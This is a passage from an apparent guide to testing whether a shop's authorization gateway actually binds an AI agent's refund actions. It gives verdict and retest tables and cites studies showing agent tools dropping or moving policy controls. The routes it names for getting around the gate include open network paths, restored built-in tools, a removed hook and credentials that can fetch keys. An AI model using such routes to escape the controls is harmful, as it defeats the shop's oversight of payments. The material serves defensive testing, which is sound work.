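The shop should write down the expected results before the tests, so that nobody can explain away a failure afterwards. The tests don't measure whether the refund policy is good. He and Yu deliberately used a policy that allowed a harmful action, and their gateway correctly carried out that action.

| Verdict | Evidence | Decision |
|---|---|---|
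| Binding | The removal test stopped every protected effect, all adapter and route tests gave the expected results, and every effect at the target has a grant or an emergency record | Accept |
| Binding for some routes | The same, except for named routes that remain open | Accept only with a loss limit, an owner and an end date for each open route |
| Advisory | A protected effect happened without a grant, and the shop can't name and limit the route | Reject as a security barrier |

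The middle verdict is for cases such as the accounting plug-in. One open route still makes the gate advisory for refunds as a whole, but the shop knows from the verdict which route to watch. Li, Ma and colleagues make a similar distinction in *Who Holds the Pen?* (2026), which presents a design for enforcing the written rules of a task. They wait to claim that an action has no bypass until an audit finds that every available path to the same effect is controlled or blocked.

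An accepted deployment needs new tests after any of these changes:

| Change | What could go wrong | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New tool | It produces a protected effect without a grant | Adapter tests for the tool, and the route tests |
| New credential | It permits refunds or can fetch a key that does | Direct requests from every account that can use it |
| New network rule | It reopens a path to the payment company | Route tests from the runtime and the sandbox |
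| Runtime update | It restores a built-in tool or removes the hook | Removal test, route tests and a scan of the configuration |

A new tool needs its own tests even if it uses a service the shop already trusts. *When Does Authorization End?* (2026) followed one policy control through each of 20 operations. The control remained in all 20 when developers used the service's code library, but only 11 of the agent tools kept it unchanged. Two tools left it out, two weakened it, and five moved it to a different decision point.

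A change outside the shop's own systems, such as the payment company adding a new way to issue refunds, does not trigger a retest. The shop should therefore keep comparing refunds with grants every hour and repeat all the tests on a fixed schedule.
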